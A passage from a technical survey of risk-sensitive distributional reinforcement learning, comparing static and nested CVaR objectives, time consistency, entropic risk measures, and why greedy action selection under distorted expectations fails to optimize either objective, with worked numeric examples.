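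Applying a single risk attitude to both kinds of uncertainty can also shrink the penalty for epistemic uncertainty when outcomes are noisy. In the normal case above, with value rising one for one with the next state, CVaR at 0.1 subtracts 1.755 times the combined standard deviation. Disagreement of σ_E = 4 between models lowers the value by 7.0 if the outcome is otherwise certain, but by only a further 1.4 if σ_A is already 10. A designer who wants the agent to avoid unfamiliar states may want the same penalty in both cases. One who wants it to explore those states while avoiding known gambles, as UA-DQN does, needs to reward epistemic uncertainty and penalize aleatoric uncertainty.

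Applying one risk measure within each model and then another across models can hide a large possible loss. Suppose an action returns a sure 0 under one model, and under another, equally likely model it returns −1,000 with probability 0.1 and 500 otherwise. CVaR at level 0.5 is 0 under the first model and 200 under the second. Applying CVaR at 0.5 across the models keeps only the lower value, so the composite value is 0 and the possible loss of 1,000 has no effect on it. The CVaR of the pooled outcomes at the same level is −100.

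## Judging risk once or at every step

Risk measures can also be layered over time. A static risk objective applies the measure once, from the start, to the return of the whole episode. To compute a nested risk objective, one begins at the last step, takes the risk measure of what that step may pay, treats the result as the value of the state where the step begins, and works back to the start in the same way. For an episode with three rewards, the static and nested versions of CVaR are

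$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left(R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left(R_0 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left(R_1 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_2)\right)\right)$$

Each inner CVaR is conditional on the state the agent has reached by then. The two expressions usually differ for α below 1. They would be equal if the mean replaced CVaR, because the average of conditional averages is the overall average.

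Andrzej Ruszczyński worked out dynamic programming for nested objectives in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, use a slightly different definition, under which the best nested value of action a in state x satisfies

$$D(x,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} D(X',a')\right]$$

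This is the Bellman equation for the best policy, with CVaR instead of the mean. Like the distributional update for a fixed policy, this update is a contraction, because CVaR changes by no more than the largest change in any outcome. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution, and the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

### A plan the agent abandons

Lim and Malik describe a small problem in which the two objectives disagree. In a version with numbers filled in, there is a 0.6 probability that the first state pays 1 and ends the episode. With probability 0.4, it pays nothing and leads to a choice between a sure 0.05 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. There is no discounting, and the CVaR level is 0.3.

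| Value at level 0.3 | Gamble at the choice | Play safe at the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, from the start | 0.467 | 0.05 |
| CVaR of what remains, on arrival at the choice | 0 | 0.05 |
| Nested CVaR, from the start | 0 | 0.05 |

Viewed from the start, a plan to gamble returns 0 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 1 otherwise. The worst 30 percent of outcomes is therefore 16 percentage points of zeros and 14 of ones, which average 0.467. A plan to play safe returns 0.05 with probability 0.4, so its worst 30 percent of outcomes are all 0.05.

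On arrival at the choice, the gamble pays 0 with probability 0.4, so its worst 30 percent of outcomes are all zeros and a CVaR recomputed there favors the safe option. The preference switches because the worst 30 percent of the whole episode includes the worst three quarters of outcomes after the bad start. Recomputing on arrival counts only the worst 30 percent of those outcomes, which is 12 percent of the episode. Any safe payment between 0 and 0.467 produces the same conflict.

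A plan preferred at the start is time consistent if it is still preferred at each later point it reaches. Rudloff, Street and Valladão, in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, call a policy time consistent if and only if the agent will carry out the decisions it has planned. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the basic principle "rather vague", because it does not specify which criterion the agent should use at the later stages.

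A risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever one future is at least as good as another in every state the agent may be in at the next step, it is also at least as good now. Static CVaR breaks this rule in the example. The two plans tie if the episode ends at once, and playing safe is better if the agent reaches the choice, yet static CVaR ranks gambling higher at the start.

Any measure that obeys the rule has the nested form. Suppose that in each possible next state the agent values the rest of the episode at some amount v. In every next state, a sure payment of that state's v is exactly as good as continuing. By the rule, it is also as good now, so the agent can replace the rest of the episode with v. Repeating this replacement at every step gives the nested formula. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that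 this and several other formulations are equivalent.

Time consistency only forbids an agent to prefer one option now if the other will look at least as good whatever the agent learns, and better in some cases. The agent can still change its mind when it gets new information. For example, an agent that maximizes the mean is time consistent, and it will drop a bet on rain when the forecast improves. Rojas and Lee therefore read the condition too strongly when they describe it as a test of whether new information can change the agent's mind about which of two things is riskier. They use this reading to argue that nested measures are unsuitable for agents that never stop learning.

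Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, adds the requirement that the best decision in a state should not depend on things that can no longer happen. The static plan violates this requirement too. If the first state had paid 0.02 instead of 1 when it ended the episode, playing safe would have been the better plan from the start, with a value of 0.02 against 0.009. The best action at the choice therefore depends on what the agent would have earned on a path it did not take.

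### Tails of tails

Nesting removes the conflict, but it lets the adversary from the previous section increase the probability of bad outcomes much more. Static CVaR at level α lets the adversary multiply a probability by at most 1/α over the whole episode, while nested CVaR allows a factor of up to 1/α at every step. At level 0.1, three steps can therefore multiply a probability by 1,000, and the value can depend entirely on outcomes with a total probability of 0.001.

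*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with one more step. The agent can accept a sure loss of 4 or go right, which pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second state. From there, whatever the agent does, it loses 5 if three more 10 percent chances all occur. At every step, the worst tenth of outcomes is the branch that leads to this loss, so the nested CVaR of going right is −5. The agent therefore takes the sure loss of 4 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of losing 5. If it went right and then, in the second state, chose the action that pays 0 unless the loss occurs, the static CVaR of its return would be −0.005.

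Compounding can occur without rare disasters. For the 100 independent normal rewards discussed earlier, the nested CVaR at level 0.1 is −75.5, while the CVaR of their total is 82.5. The nested value equals the sum of the separate CVaRs.

The nested value also depends on more than the return distribution. In the two-stage problem, the plan to gamble returns 0 with probability 0.16 and 1 otherwise. If a single random draw decided the return, nested and static CVaR would both be 0.467. Because two draws decide it, nested CVaR is 0, although the distribution is the same. Splitting the same task into shorter time steps may therefore change the objective even if the probability of each return stays the same.

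The nested value is not always more cautious than the static one. Lim and Malik give a case in which it is higher. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it passes two stages in a row and 0 otherwise, and fails each stage with probability 0.3. It succeeds with probability 0.49, so the worst half of its returns is all zeros and static CVaR at 0.5 is 0. Nested CVaR starts with the second stage, where the worst half of outcomes is three-fifths failure and two-fifths success, which is worth 0.4. Passing the first stage is therefore worth 0.4, and the same calculation there gives a nested CVaR of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

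In the adversary picture, an adversary with an allowance of 2 per step can raise the chance of failure at each stage from 0.3 to at most 0.6. An adversary with a single allowance of 2 for the whole episode can make failure certain by saving most of it for the second stage. If the alternative were a guaranteed reward of 0.05, an agent using nested CVaR would gamble, while one using static CVaR would take the guaranteed reward.

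### Precommitted and nested agents

Gagne and Dayan call static CVaR "precommitted" because the agent evaluates risk from the start and then keeps to its first plan. One can describe such an agent as changing its CVaR level during the episode. In another of their examples, the agent starts at level 0.1 and reaches a bad state with probability 0.1. The outcomes that follow from that state make up the entire worst tenth of possible outcomes, so the level there rises to 1 and the agent maximizes the mean. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) writes the precommitted objective in the nested form, with a level that depends on the step and the history so far.

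They compared the approaches in a simulated gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Every move may push it down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so as moves to the left. At level 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row beside the drop. If it had started in the bottom row with the same level, it would have headed left. The nested agent quits at once. (An agent that applies CVaR afresh in each state sets out to the right and turns back if it slips.)

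All versions maximize the mean at level 1 and the worst case as the level approaches 0, so they can differ only at levels in between. Gagne and Dayan also fitted CVaR models to the choices of 792 people in a two-step task and found that many were strongly risk-averse. The three versions gave equivalent results on these data, so the experiment does not show which of them people use, if any.

The two papers use the word "consistent" differently. Gagne and Dayan call precommitted CVaR time-consistent because the agent does what it planned. Lim and Malik call the same objective time-inconsistent because the best action can depend on past rewards as well as on the current state.

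### The entropic exception

Could some other risk measure be both static and time consistent? Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that only one family qualifies, the entropic measures. For returns, they have the form

$$V_\theta(Z) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\theta Z}\right]$$

This is the sure payment that an agent with exponential utility finds as good as Z. A positive θ makes the agent risk-averse and a negative one makes it risk-seeking. The payment approaches the mean of Z as θ goes to 0 and the worst case as θ grows.

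An entropic measure is consistent because its logarithm and exponential cancel when it is nested. If V₁ is the value after the first step, then e^(−θV₁) is the conditional mean of e^(−θZ), and averaging the conditional means gives the overall mean. In the two-stage problem, an agent with θ = 1 prefers the gamble both from the start (0.757 against 0.509) and on arrival (0.477 against 0.05). An agent with θ = 20 prefers the safe option at both points. If the return is discounted, the parameter for the return from step t on must be θγᵗ to keep the measure consistent.

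The theorem requires the value at the start to depend only on the distribution of the final outcome, a condition called law invariance. Like a distorted expectation, the measure must be monotone, and adding a sure amount to the outcome must raise its value by that amount. Any possible loss, however small or unlikely, must have a negative value. This condition, called relevance, excludes measures that depend only on the best case. New randomness must also arrive at every step, from a source rich enough to generate any bounded distribution. Kupper and Schachermayer assumed infinitely many steps, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two are enough.

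Distorted expectations are all law invariant, and they all double when every outcome doubles. Within the entropic family, only the mean and the worst case double in this way. Every other distorted expectation that satisfies relevance, including CVaR below level 1, must therefore be time-inconsistent in some problem, though not necessarily in every one. For example, if the safe payment in the two-stage example were 0.5, it would be the better choice both from the start and on arrival.

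Adding a utility function does not make a distorted objective time consistent. Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a version of their result without the condition on sure amounts, for measures that are continuous and rise whenever any possible outcome improves. The only time-consistent measures left are the certainty equivalents of expected utility. So a rank-dependent utility that meets these two conditions is time consistent only if its distortion function is h(t) = t.

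The theorem does not apply to nested CVaR, which is not law invariant. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that law invariance is a strong demand when information arrives over time, since it ignores whether the same uncertainty is resolved gradually or suddenly. They replace it with adapted law invariance, which lets the value depend on both the outcome's distribution and how information about the outcome arrives. Under mild regularity conditions, the time-consistent measures that satisfy this weaker requirement are exactly those built by nesting one-step, law-invariant risk measures. A designer can therefore nest Wang's distortion or any other spectral measure, as well as CVaR.

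### What each side says for its objective

Researchers who use static objectives mostly defend them as easier to interpret. Moghimi and Ku (2025) argue in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* that a static measure limits the worst cases over an entire episode, while a nested one assumes that a worst case can occur at each step. They add that it is hard to choose a suitable risk level for a nested measure, and that computing its policy gradients requires a model of the environment. Lim and Malik likewise find nested CVaR "hard to interpret". One can estimate static CVaR from a list of final returns, but nested CVaR also requires the probabilities at each step.

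Lim and Malik write that a static agent can take more risk once it has collected enough reward, but Moghimi and Ku write that it becomes more cautious after good luck. Either can be right for CVaR, because only returns below a threshold reduce the objective. A lucky agent therefore has reason to be careful only while its return could still fall below the threshold.

The argument for nested objectives is that the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan, and that it can find the plan by working backward without remembering past rewards. An inconsistent agent may abandon its plan or give up reward to restrict its own later choices. In the two-stage problem, an agent that uses static CVaR at the start, and knows it will recompute CVaR when it reaches the choice, would give up as much as 0.417 in reward to have the safe option removed. Nested measures also suit methods that make bad transitions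 more likely in a learned model, such as the offline algorithm of Rigter and colleagues described earlier.

Static CVaR is the more direct choice for a designer who is responsible for the distribution of final results and can make the agent keep to its first plan. Nested CVaR suits an agent that will reconsider at every step, but its level has to be set for the length and structure of the task, because a level of 0.1 is by itself a poor guide to how rare an outcome the agent will try to avoid.

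## What greedy selection produces and what dynamic programming can optimize

The most common way to make a distributional agent risk-averse is to replace the mean with a distorted expectation wherever the agent picks an action, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This rule comes from the IQN paper by Dabney and colleagues, and any agent that learns quantiles can adopt it with very little extra code. However, it does not in general optimize either the static or the nested objective.

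### The greedy rule

In state x, the agent estimates each action's distorted expectation by drawing random levels, converting them with β, and averaging the quantiles at the converted levels. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally takes a random action to explore.

The agent uses the same rule to build its learning targets. Suppose action a in state x has led to a reward r and a new state x′. The agent works out which action it would pick in x′ under the distorted expectation. It then draws fresh levels, leaves them unconverted, reads the quantiles of the picked action's return, discounts them and adds r. The quantile loss moves the estimates for x and a toward these targets. With exact distributions instead of samples, the update is

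$$Z(x,a) \stackrel{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(X',A'), \quad A' = \arg\max_{a'} D_h\left(Z(X',a')\right)$$

The distortion affects only the choice of action. The quantile levels in the target are uniform, so the network learns undistorted return distributions. If the chosen action gives a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the greedy update passes back that same distribution, whereas the nested CVaR objective at level 0.5 passes back a certain return of 0.

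In an episode with a fixed number of steps, a known model and no ties between actions, repeated updates settle the decisions in order from last to first. Each choice in the resulting policy has the best distorted expectation given the agent's later choices. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. Dabney and colleagues left open whether the distorted expectations converge in general, and whether the guarantees for agents that maximize the mean extend to any class of risk-sensitive policies.

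### Neither the static nor the nested optimum

Lim and Malik prove with two counterexamples that the greedy rule for CVaR does not, in general, converge to either the static or the nested optimum, even when the best policy depends only on the current state.

One counterexample is the two-stage problem from the previous section, with a CVaR level of 0.3. The greedy agent recomputes CVaR at the choice and plays safe, so its static CVaR is 0.05, whereas a plan to gamble would have given 0.467. Remembering past rewards would not change the agent's choice, because only one history leads to that state. The agent could also represent the optimal policy, which is to gamble there. It plays safe because the return distribution at the choice excludes the 60 percent of episodes that have already ended well.

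In the other counterexample, the agent chooses at the start between a sure reward of 0.05 and a chain of two random draws. With probability 0.6, the first draw leads to a sure reward of 1. Otherwise, a second draw gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The chain therefore gives 1 with probability 0.84, and its static CVaR is 0.467. The greedy agent learns this distribution and takes the chain. Under nested CVaR, the second draw is worth 0. The chain reaches that draw with probability 0.4, so it is also worth 0, and the nested optimum is the sure 0.05.

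The greedy agent matches the nested optimum in one problem and the static optimum in the other. All three can differ in a single problem, such as one where the agent starts by choosing between a sure 0.05 and a lottery. The lottery pays 1 immediately with probability 0.5. With probability 0.4, it leads to a draw that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. With probability 0.1, it gives the agent a choice between that same draw and a sure 0.05.

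| Plan | Static CVaR at 0.3 | Nested CVaR at 0.3 | Which method selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 0.05 at the start | 0.05 | 0.05 | nested optimization |
| Enter, then play safe | 0.15 | 0 | the greedy rule |
| Enter, then gamble | 0.333 | 0 | static optimization |

Greedy selection can fall arbitrarily far short of the optimum under the static objective. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two rounds. In each round the agent can accept a sure loss of 5 or take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. At level 0.1, the gamble's CVaR is −10, so the greedy agent accepts the loss in the last round. Gambling in the first round would then give a CVaR of −15, so it accepts the loss there too and ends with −10. If it gambled twice, both gambles would fail only 1 percent of the time. The worst tenth of outcomes would be −20 with probability 0.1 and 90 with probability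 0.9, for an average of 79. (One table in the paper prints 7.9, but the appendix has the correct figure.) Raising the prize to 1,000 raises the static optimum to 889, but the greedy agent still ends with −10. The nested optimum is −10 in both versions, so the greedy agent is already optimal under the nested objective.

Zhou and colleagues also show that ties can prevent convergence. If the sure loss in the second round is 10 instead, both options there have a CVaR of −10. The CVaR of gambling in the first round is then 79 if the agent breaks the tie in favor of the gamble, and −20 if it chooses the sure loss. Two sets of estimates that agree on every CVaR can therefore differ by 99 after one update, and an agent that breaks ties at random may switch between the two values forever. When the agent maximizes the mean, the way it breaks ties doesn't affect the means of earlier choices, because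 returns with the same mean contribute equally to them.

### Which objectives backward recursion can optimize

The failure extends beyond CVaR. Marthe and colleagues asked which objectives the same procedure can optimize without approximation in undiscounted episodes of fixed length with a known model. Working back from the last step, the procedure computes the return distribution of each action, keeps the distribution of the action that scores best under the objective, and uses it to compute the distributions one step earlier. They count an objective as optimizable if this procedure finds the best achievable score in every state of every such problem.

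Dynamic programming can optimize an objective only if the objective meets two requirements, one for each operation in the distributional Bellman equation. The equation mixes the return distributions of the possible next states and adds a reward.

The requirement for mixing is essentially the independence axiom of expected utility. Suppose an objective ranks X above Y, but ranks a mixture of Y and Z above the same mixture of X and Z. Marthe and colleagues build a problem in which chance leads either to a choice between X and Y or directly to Z, with the probabilities of the mixture. Backward recursion picks X at the choice, although a plan to pick Y would give the better return distribution from the start. The two-stage problem has exactly this form. X is the sure 0.05, Y is the gamble, and Z is a sure 1:

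| CVaR at 0.3 | X, the safe option | Y, the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.05 | 0 |
| With probability 0.4, otherwise a sure 1 | 0.05 | 0.467 |

Backward recursion can handle added rewards only if the ranking of returns does not depend on reward already received. If it did, a fixed reward c received before a choice between returns X and Y could change which one ranks higher. Backward recursion would compare X with Y, while the best plan depends on comparing X + c with Y + c.

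These requirements leave very few objectives. By the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, any continuous ranking that satisfies independence orders gambles by the expected value of some utility function f. To see what indifference to past reward does to f, take a coin flip between 0 and k, and let φ(k) be the sure payment that the agent finds equally good. The tie must survive when the agent has already received any amount x:

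$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(x) + f(x+k)\right] = f(x + \varphi(k))$$

When k is 0, the sure payment φ(0) is also 0. Differentiating once with respect to k and setting x and k to 0 shows that φ′(0) = 1/2. Differentiating twice and setting k = 0 gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f''(x) = \varphi''(0)\, f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{4} f''(x), \quad\text{so}\quad f''(x) = 4\varphi''(0)\, f'(x)$$

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore constant in x. If it is zero, f is linear and the objective is the mean. Otherwise, f is an exponential plus a constant, and the objective ranks returns in the same order as one of the entropic measures from the previous section. Kupper and Schachermayer reached the same family by asking which static measures are time consistent.

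Distorted expectations and expected utilities fail for different reasons. CVaR and the other nonlinear distortions violate independence, although every distorted expectation is indifferent to past reward because adding c to a return adds c to its value. Expected utilities all satisfy independence, but most are not indifferent to past reward. For instance, an agent with utility √x prefers a sure 3 to an even chance of 0 or 9. If it has already received 7, it prefers the gamble, because the average of √7 and √16 is 3.32, while √10 is 3.16.

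The theorem covers objectives that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance. Quantiles are not, but Marthe and colleagues note that quantiles violate independence directly. The worst case is also discontinuous, since an arbitrarily unlikely loss can change it completely. Backward recursion can still optimize it by picking the action with the best guaranteed return in each state.

Nested CVaR, which backward recursion can optimize, does not contradict the theorem, because it is not a function of the return distribution.

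The entropic measures need only one number per action. With parameter θ, the best value of action a in state x is

$$Q(x,a) = V_\theta(R) - \frac{1}{\theta}\ln \sum_{x'} p(x'|x,a)\, e^{-\theta \max_{a'} Q(x',a')}$$

An agent without a model can learn these values from experience with a variant of Q-learning that averages exponentials of the old estimate and the new target, then takes the logarithm. So none of the continuous objectives that greedy selection can optimize in every problem requires a learned return distribution. Marthe and colleagues conclude that distributional learning is beneficial for other reasons, such as more stable training.

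Adding the stock to the state removes the requirement about past reward but not the one about mixtures. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that backward recursion on the enlarged state can optimize any expected utility in undiscounted episodes of bounded length. But CVaR violates the mixture requirement, so even with the stock, an agent can't optimize CVaR by picking the action with the highest CVaR in each state.

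### Discounting

With discounting, the recursion also multiplies the return from the next state by γ, so scaling as well as shifting must leave the ranking unchanged. Distorted expectations meet this requirement, but exponential utilities do not.

An entropic agent with θ = 1 values an even chance of 0 or 4 at 0.675, so it prefers a sure payment of 1. If the same choice comes two steps into an episode with γ = 0.5, the options discounted to the start are a sure 0.25 and an even chance of 0 or 1. The agent values this gamble at 0.380, so from the start it prefers the gamble. A recursion that uses θ = 1 at every step would choose the sure payment, which is the wrong option for the return measured from the start.

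Using the parameter θγᵗ from the previous section, which Chung and Sobel worked out in 1987, fixes this, but the policy then depends on the step as well as the state. If the agent must apply one fixed criterion at every step, the mean is the only continuous objective that dynamic programming can optimize.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

Finding the best policy for a distorted expectation is harder than evaluating a given one, because when the policy is fixed, the objective can't lead to bad choices of action. Evaluation still raises the question of which statistics of the return the agent can compute without storing the whole distribution. Mark Rowland and colleagues called a set of statistics Bellman closed if, in every problem, its values for a state and action can be computed from the reward distribution and its values at the next states.

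The mean is Bellman closed by itself. The second moment is closed only together with the mean. If Z′ is the return from the next state, and the reward R is independent of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R+Z')^2\right] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[Z'] + \mathbb{E}[Z'^2]$$

An agent that stores the first two moments can compute the variance exactly. In undiscounted problems, the closed sets of expected utilities use the utility functions e^(λx), x e^(λx), x² e^(λx) and so on up to some power, for a fixed λ. With discounting, only the sets of ordinary moments, where λ = 0, are closed.

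CVaR is not closed by itself. In the example with the tie, two second-round returns both had a CVaR of −10 but led to first-round values of 79 and −20. Marthe and colleagues write that CVaR is not known to belong to any closed set. An agent can instead approximate the return distribution and compute CVaR from it.

The error in the result depends on how steep the distortion function is. The values of two return distributions under the same h differ by

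$$\int_0^1 h'(t)\left(F_1^{-1}(t) - F_2^{-1}(t)\right)dt$$

If the slope of h never exceeds L, this difference is at most L times their Wasserstein distance. The slope is at most 1/α for CVaR and 3 for the power distortion with η = −2. The risk-averse Wang distortion has no finite L, because its slope grows without limit near 0.

With N quantiles, H steps and rewards that vary over a range of width Δ, the bound on the Wasserstein error given earlier is H²Δ/(2N). The error in the distorted expectation is therefore at most

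$$\frac{L H^2 \Delta}{2N}$$

Marthe and colleagues tested this on a chain of 70 steps in which each step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. With N = 1,000 and CVaR at 0.1, L is 10 and the bound is 10 × 4,900 / 2,000 = 24.5. The return lies between 0 and 70, and its true CVaR is about 28, so the bound permits estimates from about 3 to 52. With 100 quantiles, the number Lim and Malik use in their networks, the bound would be 245, which is too large to rule out any estimate between 0 and 70.

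The measured errors were smaller than the bounds. The Wasserstein error was about half its bound of 2.45, which limits the CVaR error to about 12. Marthe and colleagues rescaled the CVaR bound by a factor of 5 to plot it with the measured CVaR error, and the two then grew together with the square of the horizon. That suggests a CVaR error of around 5, which is still more than the return's standard deviation of 4.2. They also looked for a problem that reaches the bound exactly. They found one where the projection error is as large as possible at every step, but its total error stayed below the bound.

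More quantiles reduce this kind of error, and at a fixed horizon 24,500 quantiles would guarantee an error of at most 1. But they don't reduce the error from greedy selection, which leaves the agent in the two-stage problem with 0.05 instead of 0.467 even when every return distribution is exact.

### How greedy agents compare with repaired ones

Lim and Malik repair the rule for CVaR by having the agent track how much return it still needs to reach a threshold. They prove that the repaired update leaves the optimal return distribution unchanged under certain conditions, including that a unique optimal policy exists and depends only on the current state. Whether the update converges to that distribution from other starting points is still an open question.

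They compared the two rules in a task with three decisions and γ = 0.9. Each decision is between a risky reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safe reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4, both normally distributed. At level 0.7, the CVaR of the last reward alone is 0.50 for the risky option and 0.60 for the safe one, so the greedy rule chooses the safe option there. It also does so at the two earlier decisions, which gives a CVaR of 1.86 for the whole episode. Taking the risky option all three times gives 1.93, so the greedy rule loses only about 4 percent in this case. In the experiment, the repaired agent did better than the greedy one at every level tested, from 0.5 to 0.9.

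A second test used stock options. Each day for up to 100 days, the agent could hold the option or exercise it for the amount by which the stock price had fallen below its starting value. Lim and Malik fitted a price simulator to ten large US stocks over 2005 to 2015, trained the agents in it, and tested them on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The repaired agent had the higher CVaR on both simulated and real prices, and the gap was largest at low CVaR levels. The reward in this task comes only at the end, so the agent never has past reward to take into account, and greedy selection can fail only because of how it handles mixtures of outcomes.

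The third test was the Atari game Asterix, with CVaR at 0.25 and 30 million training steps. The greedy agent had a lower CVaR and a lower mean than an agent that maximized the mean. On the same game, Dabney and colleagues had found that their risk-averse agents had higher mean scores than the risk-neutral one. But they measured game scores, while Lim and Malik measured discounted returns from the start of the game, and only in three training runs. Lim and Malik add that longer training might change the outcome.

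Zhou and colleagues designed Trajectory Q-Learning to fix this problem for any distortion. The algorithm learns a return distribution for each history of states and actions, and it includes the rewards from the start of the episode in that return. In the two-round example, an agent that has already gambled once compares the distributions of the total return. It gambles again because that gives a CVaR of 79, while accepting the loss gives −15.

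They describe the algorithm as converging to the optimal policy for all distortion risk measures, but their analysis mainly covers problems where only the rewards are random and each action leads to a known next state. The history excludes rewards, so in such problems it contains no information about random outcomes, and the agent in effect compares whole sequences of actions from the start. If the history included rewards, the past would add a known constant to every option, and the agent would choose exactly as the greedy rule does.

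The same thing happens when the next state is random. In the two-stage problem, an agent that reaches the choice can tell from its history that it has earned nothing so far. It compares a CVaR of 0.05 with a CVaR of 0 and chooses the safe action, so Trajectory Q-Learning fails on Lim and Malik's counterexample. Its guarantees are incomplete even in deterministic problems. Zhou and colleagues prove that policy evaluation converges and that each improvement step gives a policy at least as good as the last, but they could not prove that repeating the optimizing update from arbitrary estimates converges. The number of histories also grows exponentially, to about a million after 20 steps with two actions.

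Their experiments fit the favorable case. In a small gridworld, each move gives a reward of -2, each blue square gives 20, and each yellow square gives 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0. At any level up to 0.25, the CVaR of a single yellow square is 0, so a greedy agent prefers blue. But three yellow squares all give 0 with a probability of only 1 in 64, and at level 0.1 their combined reward has a CVaR of 84, compared with 60 for three blue squares. The greedy IQN agent settled on the blue squares and learned its route from the end back to the start. Lim and Malik's method did slightly better, and Trajectory Q-Learning achieved the highest CVaR.

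In a second task, a car had to climb a hill while its actions could incur random penalties. Trajectory Q-Learning clearly outperformed a greedy agent under the CVaR, Wang and power distortions when the penalties were large, but both agents learned good policies when the penalties were small.

### When the greedy rule is good enough

Greedy selection finds an optimal policy if, in every state, some action's return is at least as high as every alternative's at every quantile level, given the best choices afterward. Mixing return distributions and adding rewards preserve this ordering, so the policy that takes these actions is optimal for every distortion. But a distortion adds little in such problems, since the mean already favors the same actions.

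Marthe and colleagues offer a different defense. Greedy agents with a distorted objective sometimes reach a higher mean return, or reach it faster, than agents that maximize the mean throughout training. The distortion changes what the agent tries, so one can treat it as a way to influence exploration and judge it by the final average score. The agent's failure to maximize its distorted expectation then doesn't matter. A designer who chose CVaR to limit losses over the whole episode cannot use this defense, and would have to measure the CVaR of complete episodes to find out whether greedy selection had improved it.

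## Optimizing the whole-return objective by tracking past reward

Greedy selection fails for CVaR because the CVaR of the remaining return leaves out what could have happened elsewhere in the episode. A target set at the start can provide that information in later states. In each state, the agent then picks the action that minimizes its average shortfall below the target, and dynamic programming can find the policy that minimizes this shortfall.

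### A threshold in place of a tail

Let the shortfall below a threshold s be s minus the return, or zero if the return is at least s. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is the best value of a simple expression in s:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_s \left( s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(s - Z,\, 0)\right] \right)$$

Raising s by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and the average shortfall by that amount times the probability of a return below s. This improves the objective as long as that probability is less than α, so the best threshold is the α-quantile. For the return of −10, 0, 5 or 20 from earlier sections, the 0.25-quantile is 0 and the average shortfall is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives 0 − 1/0.25 = −4, as before.

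Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this formula in *Markov decision processes with average-value-at-risk criteria* (2011) to find the best policy for static CVaR. If s is fixed, the best policy is the one with the lowest average shortfall. That is an expected utility objective, with utility min(z − s, 0), so it satisfies independence. Past reward can still change which action is best, so the agent adds a running threshold to its state. After a reward r, the new threshold is

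$$s' = \frac{s - r}{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, an agent that needs 10 and receives 1 still needs 10, because later rewards count for less.

In the two-stage problem with a CVaR level of 0.3, the best threshold is 1. An agent that reaches the choice has earned nothing, so its threshold is still 1. The gamble falls short of this threshold by 0.4 on average, while the safe reward of 0.05 falls short by 0.95, so the agent gambles as planned. It reaches the choice with probability 0.4, so its CVaR from the start is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4/0.3 = 0.467.

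### Searching for the threshold

The agent does not know the best threshold in advance, because it is a quantile of the return under a policy the agent has yet to find. In the two-stage problem, the best plan and its score depend on s as follows:

| Threshold s | Plan with the lower average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | play safe | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | play safe | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | gamble | 0.233 |
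| 1 | gamble | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | gamble | −0.70 |

The score has two peaks, at thresholds of 0.05 and 1. This affects the procedure that Lim and Malik attribute to Bäuerle and Ott, which alternates between finding the best policy for the current threshold and resetting the threshold to the α-quantile of that policy's return. If the threshold starts at 0.05, the best policy is to play safe. The 0.3-quantile of that policy's return is also 0.05, so the procedure stops there, with the same CVaR that greedy selection achieves.

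A grid search avoids the trap by trying many thresholds. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid, combined with dynamic programming, comes as close to the best CVaR as the designer wants, though the designer has to choose the grid's range case by case. They assume that moving the threshold by ε changes the score by at most ε, but above the highest possible return the score changes by (1/α − 1)ε, or 9ε at α = 0.1. Low CVaR levels therefore need a finer grid than this assumption implies.

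### Learning for many thresholds

A running threshold makes the state space larger, and an agent that learns from experience may need to see each transition many times with different thresholds. Lim and Malik's algorithm avoids this by learning a single return distribution for each state and action that doesn't depend on the threshold. At the start of an episode, the agent takes the action with the highest CVaR and sets its threshold to the α-quantile of that action's return. It then updates the threshold after each reward and picks the action with the lowest average shortfall below it. The algorithm stores thresholds with the recorded transitions so that it can use the same rule to choose the next action in its learning targets.

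The shortcut works only if one return distribution per action is enough. If the best later decisions depend on past reward, so does the return from an action, and a single distribution cannot represent every case. Stored thresholds also go out of date as the policy changes.

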